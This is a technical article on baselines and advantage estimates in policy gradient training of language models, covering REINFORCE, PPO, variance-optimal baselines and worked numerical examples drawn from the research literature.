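# Baselines and Relative Advantages in Policy Gradient Training: Variance, Bias and Reward Hacking

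## How a language model is trained from rewards

Policy gradient methods are reinforcement learning algorithms that train a system on its own outputs. The system randomly samples an output, which receives a numerical score called the reward. The algorithm then slightly adjusts the system's parameters to make that output more or less likely, in proportion to the reward. Ronald Williams published the basic algorithm, REINFORCE, in 1992, for neural networks that were tiny by present standards. Developers of large language models now use algorithms derived from it in post-training, which turns a model that continues text into one that follows instructions or solves problems.

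Most policy gradient methods in use today subtract a reference level, called the baseline, from the reward, so an output counts as good only if its reward exceeds the baseline. For language models, the baseline is often the average reward of several responses to the same prompt. Subtracting it can greatly reduce noise in training and, under fairly mild conditions, does not change the average training update. However, several popular refinements break those conditions, and no baseline can correct a reward that measures the wrong thing.

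### Policy, prompt and reward

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a sampler draws one, the drawn token joins the text, and the cycle repeats until the model draws a special token that ends the response. The probability of a whole response $y$ is therefore a product:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

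Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written and $\theta$ for the model's parameters. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution the policy, and use the word for both the distribution over whole responses and the distribution over the next token.

The reward $r$ usually comes from one of two sources. One is a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons. Annotators pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the network learns to give that response the higher score. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form, in which the probability that annotators prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ for a prompt $x$ is $\sigma(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l))$, where $R$ is the network's score and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This probability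 depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt would not change how well the reward model fits the comparisons. The zero point of its scale is therefore arbitrary.

The other source of rewards is an automatic checker, which compares a final answer with a known solution or runs a program against tests. It typically returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so the expected reward on a prompt is the success rate $p$, the probability that the current policy answers correctly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) treats training on such verifiable rewards as the newest branch of post-training. Preference training is older and more established, but Lambert considers its reward signal at best a proxy for what the developers want. The mathematics below is the same for both.

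### From expected reward to an update rule

Training aims to raise the expected reward. For a single prompt that is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)$$

and the full objective averages this over prompts. To climb, one needs the gradient of $J$, the direction in parameter space in which expected reward rises fastest. Nobody can compute the sum directly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of a hundred tokens. Sampling is the obvious way out, but differentiating the sum gives $\sum_y r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and in that form the responses no longer carry their probabilities as weights, so an average over samples does not estimate it.

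A line of calculus fixes this. The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, which rearranges to $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$. Substituting puts the probability back in front of each term:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

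This is the policy gradient identity. The right-hand side is an average over responses drawn from the model, so we can estimate it by sampling a few responses, computing the bracketed term for each and taking the mean. The vector $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is called the score of the response, a term from statistics that is unrelated to the reward. It points in the direction that makes $y$ more probable.

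The reward only multiplies the score and is never differentiated, so it can come from a compiler or a human verdict. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so the score of a response is the sum of its tokens' scores, which ordinary deep learning software can easily compute.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, defined REINFORCE as the family of updates of the form

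$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

REINFORCE samples a response, subtracts a baseline $b$ from its reward, and moves the parameters along the response's score by that difference times a step size $\alpha$. A positive difference makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The name is an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility", where the offset is the baseline and the eligibility is what is now called the score. Williams proved that, with one constant step size for all parameters, the average update equals $\alpha$ times the true gradient for any baseline that does not depend on the sampled output once the input is fixed. Setting $b = 0$ gives the plain version derived above.

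### One action or many

A model's response can be treated as a single action or as a sequence of actions. In the one-action view, also called the bandit view, the model chooses the whole response at once and receives a reward for it. In the token-by-token view, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, formalize the token-by-token view as a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice. This process is unusually simple because the next state is just the current text plus the chosen token, so the environment adds no randomness, and the reward is zero until the token that ends the response. Reinforcement learning in other areas often discounts later rewards, but language-model training almost never does because, as Lambert points out, the reward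 applies to the completed response and there is no principled reason to count an early token for less.

The choice of view makes no difference for plain REINFORCE. The final reward multiplies the score of every token, whether the token belongs to the pivotal step in a proof or is the comma after it. Williams reported in 1992 that the version of REINFORCE for multi-step episodes was especially slow, and attributed this to its spreading credit or blame evenly over all past steps.

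The token view pays off once there is some estimate of how things stand partway through a response. The value function $V(s)$ is the expected final reward from a given state $s$, whether a bare prompt or a partial response, if the current policy writes the rest. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the same expectation when the next token is fixed to be $a$. The advantage is the difference:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

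The advantage measures how much better a choice is than what the policy would get on average from the same point. Suppose a model solves an algebra problem 30% of the time, so the value of the prompt is 0.3, and a particular opening move raises its chance to 0.6. If a single token commits the model to that move, the token's advantage is 0.3. If a later sign error drops the value from 0.6 to 0.05, the token that makes the error has an advantage of −0.55. Because the text so far and the chosen token fully determine the next state, and reward comes only at the end, a token's advantage is the change in value it causes. The advantages along a response therefore add up to the final reward minus the value of the prompt. If the whole response is treated as one action, its advantage is this total, $r - V(x)$.

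Both quantities depend on the current policy. As the model improves, $V$ rises, and a correct answer that once had an advantage of 0.7 may later have one of 0.05. Nobody knows $V$ exactly, so training code multiplies the score by an estimate of the advantage, which practitioners also call an advantage.

### Proximal policy optimization

The algorithm that carried these ideas into language-model training is proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. REINFORCE takes one step per batch of samples and throws the batch away. PPO takes several, and after the first step the samples come from a policy slightly older than the one in training. To correct for that, PPO weights each token by an importance ratio $\rho$, its probability under the policy being trained divided by its probability under the policy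 that produced it. The objective for one token is

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

where the clip function holds $\rho$ between the two limits and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. At the start of each batch $\rho$ is 1 and the step is an ordinary policy gradient step. Once a token with positive advantage has become more than 20% likelier, its gradient vanishes; likewise once a token with negative advantage has become more than 20% less likely. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no clipping or other restraint, though a single task accounts for the negative sign. Clipping removes the incentive to go further. It is not a hard limit on the ratio, a point that *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement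 Learning for Robotics* (2026) makes explicitly.

PPO gets its advantages from a critic, a learned network that estimates the value function at every token. For a language model, the critic is usually another large language model, and Shen and colleagues estimate that it roughly doubles memory and compute use. This overhead is a major reason many developers now omit the critic and instead score a group of responses to the same prompt against one another.

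### Why noise is expensive

The error in a gradient estimate comes from bias and variance. Bias is the difference between the estimate's average over all possible samples and the true gradient. Variance is the expected squared distance between the estimate and that average, summed over parameters. The REINFORCE estimate is unbiased, but its variance can be so high that the estimate from a given sample points in almost any direction.

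Lambert attributes the variance to small numbers of sampled responses, the randomness of generation, and sparse rewards, where outcomes are either 0 or 1. Averaging over $N$ independent samples divides the variance by $N$, so halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. This requires a lot of computing for reasoning models, whose answers can run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens.

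The alternative to more samples is smaller steps. Let $g$ be the true gradient, $\sigma^2$ the variance of a one-sample estimate, and $L$ a bound on how sharply $J$ curves. A step of size $\alpha$ along an unbiased estimate from $N$ samples then raises expected reward, on average, by at least

$$\alpha \lVert g \rVert^2 - \frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\left(\lVert g \rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\right)$$

The gain grows with $\alpha$ and the penalty with $\alpha^2$, and noise appears only in the penalty. The step that maximizes this bound is

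$$\alpha^* = \frac{1}{L}\cdot\frac{\lVert g \rVert^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2 + \sigma^2/N}$$

If the noise term $\sigma^2/N$ is 99 times $\lVert g \rVert^2$, the best step size and the guaranteed progress are both a hundredth of what they would be with an exact gradient. In practice, practitioners do not know $L$ or $\sigma^2$ and tune the step size by trial, but they face the same tradeoff between taking larger steps and limiting the effect of noise.

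Some methods reduce variance but introduce bias. Replacing the final reward with a critic's prediction partway through a response removes the randomness of the remaining tokens from the estimate but adds the critic's errors. PPO's clipping is similar. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as a way to shrink large gradients and lower their variance, which permits larger steps.

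### When every reward is positive

Much of the noise in plain REINFORCE comes from where zero falls on the reward scale, not from chance variation in the answers.

Suppose a model with one parameter $\theta$ gives either a correct or a wrong answer to one prompt, with success rate $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The score is $1-p$ for the correct answer and $-p$ for the wrong one. The model starts at $p = 0.5$, and we compare two checkers. One gives a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one, and the other gives 11 and 10. Both reward the correct answer by 1 more than the wrong one. With no baseline and a step size of 1, the updates to $\theta$ are as follows.

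| | Rewards 1 and 0 | Rewards 11 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Update after a correct answer | +0.5 | +5.5 |
| Update after a wrong answer | 0 | −5.0 |
| Average update | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Variance of the update | 0.0625 | 27.56 |
| Batches of 16 that push toward the wrong answer | none | about 40% |

Both columns have the same average because they estimate the same gradient. But in the right-hand column, every sampled answer gets pushed up, the wrong one nearly as hard as the right one. The correct answer gains on average only because its push is 10% stronger, and that difference becomes clear only after a large number of samples. The variance is 441 times higher. If a batch of 16 contains seven correct answers and nine wrong ones, the update favors the wrong answer. The example is realistic because the comparisons used to train a reward model do not fix its zero point.

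The noise can do lasting harm. When an update makes an answer more likely, that answer is sampled more often and reinforced again, so an early run of luck can leave the better answer too rare to recover. Williams described this for a single unit with two outputs and rewards that are always positive. With $b = 0$, the parameter follows a biased random walk. Its expected motion is always toward the better output, but it has a nonzero probability of settling permanently on the worse one. With a baseline between the two rewards, every update goes toward the better output, whichever one the unit samples. In the example above, a baseline of 10.5 makes the update exactly +0.25 after either answer.

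## Why subtracting a baseline reduces variance

In the two-answer example, subtracting a baseline of 10.5 did not change the average update because the score of a randomly sampled response averages zero. It removed the noise by cancelling a random term that the reward's offset had added to every sample. How much noise a baseline cancels depends on its value, and the best value is often not the average reward.

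### The average score is zero

Write $\psi(y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the score of a response. For a fixed prompt, its average over responses sampled from the policy is

$$\mathbb{E}[\psi(y)] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible responses sum to 1 for every setting of the parameters, so the gradient of the sum is zero. A change that makes one response more likely must make others less likely by the same total amount. The gradient can be moved outside the sum because developers cap the length of responses, so there are finitely many of them. In the two-answer example, the score is $1-p$ with probability $p$ and $-p$ with probability $1-p$, so its expected value is $p(1-p) - (1-p)p = 0$.

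It follows that a baseline leaves the expected update alone:

$$\mathbb{E}[(r-b)\,\psi] = \mathbb{E}[r\,\psi] - b\,\mathbb{E}[\psi] = \nabla_\theta J$$

The baseline does not have to be constant. If $b$ is random but independent of the sampled response given the prompt, then $\mathbb{E}[b\,\psi] = \mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[\psi] = 0$, and the result still holds. A baseline may therefore depend on the prompt, on rewards from earlier batches, or on the rewards of other independently sampled responses. The same argument applies to each token, so the baseline for a token may also depend on the text before it.

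The baseline must not depend on the response it is subtracted from. In the extreme case, a baseline equal to the response's own reward makes every update zero, and the model learns nothing.

The proof shows that $b\,\psi$ is zero on average, but it is usually not zero on a single sample. With $b = 10$ and $p = 0.5$, it is $+5$ after a correct answer and $-5$ after a wrong one. When the rewards are 11 and 10, the product $r\,\psi$ contains the same $\pm 5$, so subtracting $b\,\psi$ removes it.

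Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a case of a general statistical method, the control variate. To estimate the average of a noisy quantity $f$, one subtracts a second noisy quantity $\varphi$ whose average one already knows. The variance of the difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(f - \varphi) = \mathrm{Var}(f) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,\varphi) + \mathrm{Var}(\varphi)$$

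Subtracting $\varphi$ from $f$ reduces variance when $2\operatorname{Cov}(f, \varphi) > \operatorname{Var}(\varphi)$. Here $f = r\,\psi$ and $\varphi = b\,\psi$. They often vary together because they share the factor $\psi$, but subtraction isn't guaranteed to help for every $b$.

### The gradient as a covariance

Because the average score is zero, the policy gradient is also the covariance between the reward and the score:

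$$\mathrm{Cov}(r, \psi) = \mathbb{E}[r\,\psi] - \mathbb{E}[r]\,\mathbb{E}[\psi] = \mathbb{E}[r\,\psi] = \nabla_\theta J$$

Han and Hu build their analysis of baselines on this identity. Adding a constant to one argument of a covariance does not change it, so only differences between rewards affect the gradient. If a checker returned 10 for every response, the covariance would be zero and there would be nothing to learn. REINFORCE without a baseline would still move the parameters by $10\,\alpha\,\psi$ after each sample, in a direction set entirely by chance.

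In the two-answer example, the covariance is $p(1-p)$ times the gap between the two rewards, which is why both checkers produced the same average update. The identity requires the score to have zero mean, which can fail when an algorithm clips importance ratios on samples from an older policy.

### Variance as a quadratic in the baseline

Let $g$ be the true gradient, as before. The variance of a one-sample estimate is its expected squared length minus the squared length of its mean:

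$$\mathrm{Var}(b) = \mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)^2 \lVert\psi\rVert^2\big] - \lVert g \rVert^2$$

The last term does not depend on $b$, since no admissible baseline changes the mean. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(b) = b^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\psi\rVert^2 - 2b\,\mathbb{E}\big[r\lVert\psi\rVert^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[r^2\lVert\psi\rVert^2\big] - \lVert g \rVert^2$$

This is a parabola in $b$ that opens upward. Its derivative is $2b\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\psi\rVert^2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[r\lVert\psi\rVert^2]$, which equals zero at

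$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\lVert\psi\rVert^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\lVert\psi\rVert^2}$$

Completing the square gives the extra variance that any other baseline incurs:

$$\mathrm{Var}(b) - \mathrm{Var}(b^*) = \mathbb{E}\lVert\psi\rVert^2\,(b - b^*)^2$$

The baseline that reduces variance the most is an average of the rewards, weighted by the squared length of each response's score. A response with a longer score moves the parameters further for each unit of reward left after subtraction, so it adds more noise when the baseline is far from its reward.

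Using no baseline is the same as using $b = 0$, so by the excess formula a baseline lowers variance if it lies between 0 and $2b^*$. Outside that range it raises variance, and the increase has no upper limit. A baseline that misses $b^*$ by 10% loses only 1% of the possible reduction, because the loss depends on the square of the relative error.

*KL for a KL* (Oh, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies this to distillation, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher on text the student writes. The reward for each token is its log-probability under the teacher minus its log-probability under the student. The baseline can be the average of this reward over possible next tokens, but computing it exactly requires the whole vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. The paper approximates it from the student's few most likely tokens. Even with five tokens, which left a visible error in the baseline,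 the trained student did about as well as with the exact average.

The formula for $b^*$ has a second form, which *DORA* (2026), a paper on large-scale reinforcement learning systems, states for language-model training:

$$b^* = \mathbb{E}[r] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(r, \lVert\psi\rVert^2\big)}{\mathbb{E}\lVert\psi\rVert^2}$$

The average reward is the best baseline exactly when reward is uncorrelated with the squared length of the score. This holds, for example, if every output's score has the same length. Keane and Gao (2022), in *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines*, prove that this condition makes the average optimal, but expect it hardly ever to hold in practice. If the correlation is not zero, using the average reward adds $\mathrm{Cov}(r, \lVert\psi\rVert^2)^2 / \mathbb{E}\lVert\psi\rVert^2$ to the variance compared with the best baseline.

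### Two answers, worked through

The two-answer policy is simple enough to calculate everything exactly. With rewards 1 and 0, a correct answer produces an update of $(1-b)(1-p)$ for a step size of 1, and a wrong answer produces $(0-b)(-p) = bp$. The difference between them is $1-p-b$. A quantity that takes one value with probability $p$ and another with probability $1-p$ has variance $p(1-p)$ times the squared difference, so

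$$\mathrm{Var}(b) = p(1-p)\,(1-p-b)^2$$

The variance falls to zero when the baseline is $b^* = 1-p$, the failure rate, whereas the average reward is $p$, the success rate. For general rewards $r_1$ for the correct answer and $r_0$ for the wrong one, the best baseline is $(1-p)\,r_1 + p\,r_0$, which weights each answer's reward by the probability of the other answer.

The two rules agree at $p = 0.5$, which is why a baseline of 10.5 cut the variance from about 27.6 to 0 when the rewards were 11 and 10.

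At other success rates the two rules come apart, as these figures for rewards of 1 and 0 show.

| Success rate $p$ | Best baseline | Variance with no baseline | Variance with the average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0729 | 0.0576 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1029 | 0.0336 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.0189 | 0.0336 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0009 | 0.0576 |

Subtracting the average reward lowers variance when $p$ is below two thirds and raises it when $p$ is above that. At $p = 0.9$, the variance is 64 times what it would be without a baseline.

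When the policy answers correctly with probability $p = 0.9$, the true gradient is 0.09. With no baseline, a correct answer produces an update of 0.1 and a wrong answer produces none, so nine samples in ten are close to the true gradient. With a baseline of 0.9, a correct answer produces 0.01 and a wrong answer produces 0.81, so the updates vary more and 90% of the expected update comes from the rare failures. A batch of 16 contains no failures about 19% of the time, and its average update is then 0.01, a ninth of the true gradient.

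Reward and score length are strongly negatively correlated here. The correct answer is common, so its score has length 0.1, while the rare wrong answer has a score of length 0.9. The covariance between reward and squared score length is $-0.072$. Dividing it by the mean squared score length, 0.09, gives $-0.8$, so the best baseline is 0.1 rather than the mean reward of 0.9.

Zero does well here partly because a 0-or-1 checker happens to put it close to $b^*$. If we add 10 to both rewards at $p = 0.9$, the best baseline becomes 10.1 and the average reward becomes 10.9. Using the average as the baseline still gives a variance of 0.0576, but using no baseline now gives 9.18. The average shifts with the rewards, so it avoids the worst errors even when it is not the best choice.

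The two-answer case is also special because a single baseline value can remove all the noise. Keane and Gao analyze a choice among three options with rewards of 0, 0.7 and 1, where the policy has one parameter per option. Removing all the noise would take nine baseline values, one for each combination of option and parameter. When the three options are equally likely, their score vectors have the same length, so the average reward is the best single baseline. It lowers the variance from 0.273 to 0.059, which is still as large as the squared length of the gradient.

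### The average reward in long-running tasks

The average reward became the standard baseline well before anyone had a general proof for it. Weaver and Tao recount the early history in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2001 conference paper posted online in 2013. Richard Sutton proposed the average in 1984 based on intuition and experiments. Williams found no principled way to choose among baselines. In 1990 Peter Dayan solved the case of two outputs. His solution was the formula above, which weights each reward by the other output's probability, and it beat the average in his experiments.

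Weaver and Tao studied a different problem, in which an agent acts indefinitely, receives a reward at every step, and tries to maximize its long-run average reward. They started from GPOMDP, an algorithm by Jonathan Baxter and Peter Bartlett that multiplies each reward by a running sum of past scores. At each step, the algorithm multiplies the existing sum by a discount factor $\gamma$, so older scores count less. A low $\gamma$ biases the gradient estimate because it gives too little weight to the delayed effects of actions, while a $\gamma$ near 1 makes the estimate noisy.

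Weaver and Tao subtracted a constant $b$ from every reward and proved that the constant that minimizes the variance of the gradient estimate approaches the long-run average reward as $\gamma$ approaches 1 and the run grows long. They assumed that rewards and scores are bounded and that the system settles into a single steady state. Their conference paper proves the result for each action's contribution separately, and a companion technical report handles the correlations between contributions.

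When $\gamma$ is near 1, the score of an action multiplies a sum of very many later rewards. The action noticeably affects only the first few, and the rest have the same average whatever the agent did. Any correlation between the length of the score vector and the rewards is limited to those first few, so it is negligible relative to the whole sum.

Weaver and Tao's experiments agree with the theorem. On a system with three states, they tried constant baselines from just above zero to 1.4 times the average reward, making 300 gradient estimates for each. The best constant was about 0.6 times the average at $\gamma = 0.4$ and very close to the average at $\gamma = 0.99$. They then trained 100 controllers with an average-reward baseline and 100 without a baseline on the acrobot, a simulated gymnast on a high bar. All but a few of the controllers trained with the baseline matched the best one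 they could write by hand, a level the others reached far less reliably. In a third task, steering a puck to a target, the baseline made learning more consistent and gave a statistically significant lead early in training.

Greensmith and colleagues, two of whom had developed GPOMDP, derived the general formulas for $b^*$ and the excess variance in 2004. The formulas cover baselines that are constant, that vary by state, or that depend only on what the agent can observe. The derivation assumes finitely many states, bounded rewards and scores, and a system that can get from any state to any other and does not cycle with a fixed period. The formulas hold exactly for independent samples when the expected future reward is known. Successive steps of one long run are not independent, so for those they proved upper bounds on the variance, which depend on how quickly the influence of past states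 fades. This complication does not arise for whole responses in language-model training, because the model samples its responses to a prompt independently.

They concluded that the average can be suboptimal, which seems to conflict with Weaver and Tao, but a long run of the p = 0.9 question shows how both results can hold. Suppose a model answers the question repeatedly, and the return for each answer is its own reward plus all later rewards, discounted by 0.99 per step. The later rewards add 89.1 on average whatever the model answers now, so the average return is 90 and the best baseline for the return is 89.2. Per reward, as in Weaver and Tao's setup, these baselines are 0.9 and 0.892, and they converge as $\gamma$ approaches 1. But the gap between the baselines for the return stays at 0.8, so using the average still adds $0.09 \times 0.8^2 = 0.0576$ to the variance compared with the best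 baseline, exactly as it does for a single answer. Using no baseline would add 716.

In experiments by Greensmith and colleagues, using the average as the baseline instead of the best constant did little harm. Over 500 runs on the three-state system, the optimal baseline gave more accurate gradients than the average, and both were far more accurate than using no baseline. At 28 points along a training run on a larger version of the puck task, the average performed almost identically to an estimate of the best constant. Their explanation is that expected future reward in this task probably varied little relative to its overall level, so the correlation term hardly mattered. A baseline that varied with the puck's position and speed did better than either.

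Weaver and Tao's limit does not apply to language-model training, even though this training rarely uses discounting. A response usually receives one reward that depends on the whole response, so there is no long series of unaffected later rewards to weaken the correlation.

### What changes for a language model

The two-answer example exaggerates the problem with the average reward in one respect. A language model's response contains many choices that don't affect whether it is correct, such as whether to write "so" or "thus", and each adds noise to the gradient.

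Suppose the model at $p = 0.9$ also makes wording choices of this kind, each an even coin flip with its own parameter. Each choice adds $0.5^2 = 0.25$ to the squared length of the score, whether the answer is correct or wrong.

| Irrelevant choices per response | Best baseline | Variance with no baseline | Variance with the average reward | Variance with the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.0009 | 0.0576 | 0 |
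| 1 | 0.69 | 0.226 | 0.080 | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.901 | 0.148 | 0.143 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 22.50 | 2.308 | 2.307 |

With just one irrelevant wording choice, subtracting the average reward is better than using no baseline. With a hundred, the average is practically optimal and reduces variance almost tenfold. These choices contribute equally to the scores of correct and wrong answers, so they weaken the correlation between reward and score length. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the average is close to optimal when this correlation is weak.

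This argument depends on all responses containing the same number of choices, and they do not. A response's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. Given the text so far, each new token's score is zero on average, by the same proof as for whole responses, so the cross terms between tokens cancel in expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\psi\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \lVert\psi_t\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the score of token $t$. The squared length of the score accumulates as the model writes, much as the squared distance of a random walk does, so we expect longer responses to have longer scores. If response length is also correlated with success or failure, the squared length of the score is again correlated with the reward. Han and Hu conclude that this may put the average reward far from the best baseline for language models.

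Suppose half of the responses are correct, and correct ones run to 2,000 tokens while wrong ones run to 8,000, as can happen when a model makes a mistake and keeps trying. If the squared score grows by 1 unit per 1,000 tokens, the best baseline is 0.2 rather than the average reward of 0.5. The expected squared update, which is the variance plus a term that does not depend on the baseline, is 0.8 with the best baseline, 1.0 with no baseline, and 1.25 with the average. If the correct responses are the long ones instead, the best baseline is 0.8, and the expected squared updates are 0.8, 4.0 and 1.25, respectively. The average is equally far from the best baseline in both cases, but it is worse than no baseline only when the wrong responses are longer.

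### Attempts to use the optimal baseline

Calculating $b^*$ directly requires the length of each response's gradient, but ordinary training code computes only the combined gradient of a batch. *DORA* calls the direct calculation generally impractical for text generation, so researchers have looked for substitutes that take little computation.

The simplest is the number of tokens. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, assume that the scores of different tokens point in roughly unrelated directions and that their lengths all follow the same distribution. The squared score is then proportional to the length $\ell$ of the response, and the best baseline becomes an average weighted by length:

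$$b = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i\, r_i}{\sum_i \ell_i}$$

The length-weighted method was compared with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation of its rewards. Both methods trained the same model on mathematics problems, with eight responses per problem. Accuracy on single attempts barely differed. The length-weighted method scored 68.5% and GRPO 68.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and they scored 50.0% and 50.2% respectively on the 2025 AIME. With 16 attempts per problem, the length-weighted method solved 85.3% of the 2025 problems and GRPO solved 81.3%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the baseline, because the length-weighted method also omits the division by the standard deviation.

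Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, tested the assumption about length and found that it failed. They estimated the squared score of each token from the model's output probabilities alone, as

$$1 - 2\,\pi(y_t) + \sum_v \pi(v)^2$$

where $\pi(y_t)$ is the probability of the chosen token and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This is the squared gradient with respect to the raw outputs that the model turns into probabilities. It is close to 0 when the model is nearly certain of the token it writes, and larger when the model is unsure. By this measure, responses of the same length had widely varying scores, and within a group of responses to one prompt the longer ones had shorter scores. A long stretch of routine algebra may add less to the score than a few uncertain words. The measure is itself an approximation, since it assumes that gradients deeper in the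 network stay in proportion to those at the output.

Li and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with several baselines. The table shows the model's best accuracy (in percent) during training with each one. None of these three methods divides by the standard deviation.

| Baseline | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the other responses | 24.4 | 29.0 | 74.5 | 90.6 |
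| Average weighted by length | 27.3 | 35.3 | 84.5 | 93.3 |
| Average weighted by estimated squared score | 30.1 | 33.1 | 80.6 | 90.8 |

Both weighted averages beat the plain one on all four tests. Weighting by length rests on an assumption that Li and colleagues had just rejected, yet it beat the better-founded weighting by estimated scores on three of the four. But training with the length-weighted average collapsed early, while training with the estimated scores stayed stable for longer before collapsing. It is therefore hard to attribute the gains in accuracy to a closer approximation of $b^*$. Li and colleagues got their best results with a separate baseline for each token position.

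Evidence from outside language models also suggests that the optimal baseline helps less in practice than in theory. Keane and Gao proved that it can be better than the value function by an arbitrarily large factor, then trained networks to predict each of them on two simulated control tasks, a walking robot and a lunar lander. Adding the learned optimal baseline to PPO gave no meaningful improvement over 50 replications per task. They also froze 12 policies from each task and measured the gradient variance of plain REINFORCE with each baseline. The value function gave the lower variance, even though the optimal baseline can never do worse in theory. Keane and Gao attribute this to estimation error. The optimal baseline is a ratio of two quantities that a network must learn from noisy gradients, while the value function is a simple average of returns.

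## How a baseline changes the course of learning

Variance describes the noise in a single update, but training consists of many updates, and each one changes the policy that produces the next samples. Two baselines can therefore give updates with the same mean and variance but lead to different final policies, because they differ in which samples they make more likely.

### Equal variance, opposite directions

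The excess variance depends only on the squared distance between $b$ and $b^*$, so baselines equally far above and below $b^*$ give the same variance. For the two-answer policy with rewards 1 and 0 and a success rate of 0.1, the minimum-variance baseline $b^*$ is 0.9. The table compares baselines 1 below and 1 above this value, for a step size of 1.

| | Baseline −0.1 | Baseline 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
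| Update after a correct answer (10% of samples) | +0.99 | −0.81 |
| Update after a wrong answer (90% of samples) | −0.01 | +0.19 |
| Average update | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| Variance of the update | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Both rewards exceed the low baseline, so every sampled answer becomes more likely. Nine samples in ten are wrong, and each wrong one makes the correct answer slightly less likely. Progress depends on the occasional correct sample, which produces a large step toward the correct answer. With the high baseline, every sampled answer becomes less likely. The typical sample is wrong, so the typical step is toward the correct answer, but each correct sample undoes about four such steps.

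Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, call the first pattern committal and the second non-committal. A committal policy settles early on whichever actions it happened to sample, while a non-committal one keeps trying alternatives but may be slow to settle on the best.

### Natural policy gradient on three arms

Chung and colleagues demonstrated the difference on a three-armed bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of three actions, or arms. The arms gave fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The learner used natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by the change in the policy's probabilities, rather than the change in its parameters as ordinary policy gradient does. To do this, it multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, $\mathbb{E}[\psi\psi^\top]$.

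Suppose the policy has one parameter per action and converts them to probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each parameter and divides by the total. Sampling action $a$ then changes only that action's parameter:

$$\theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a + \alpha\,\frac{r-b}{\pi(a)}$$

The ordinary gradient changes $\theta_a$ by $\alpha(r-b)(1-\pi(a))$ and slightly adjusts the other parameters. As an action's probability approaches 1, the ordinary step shrinks to zero but the natural step does not. Learning with the natural gradient is therefore much faster when the exact gradient is available, but riskier when the gradient has to be estimated from a sample.

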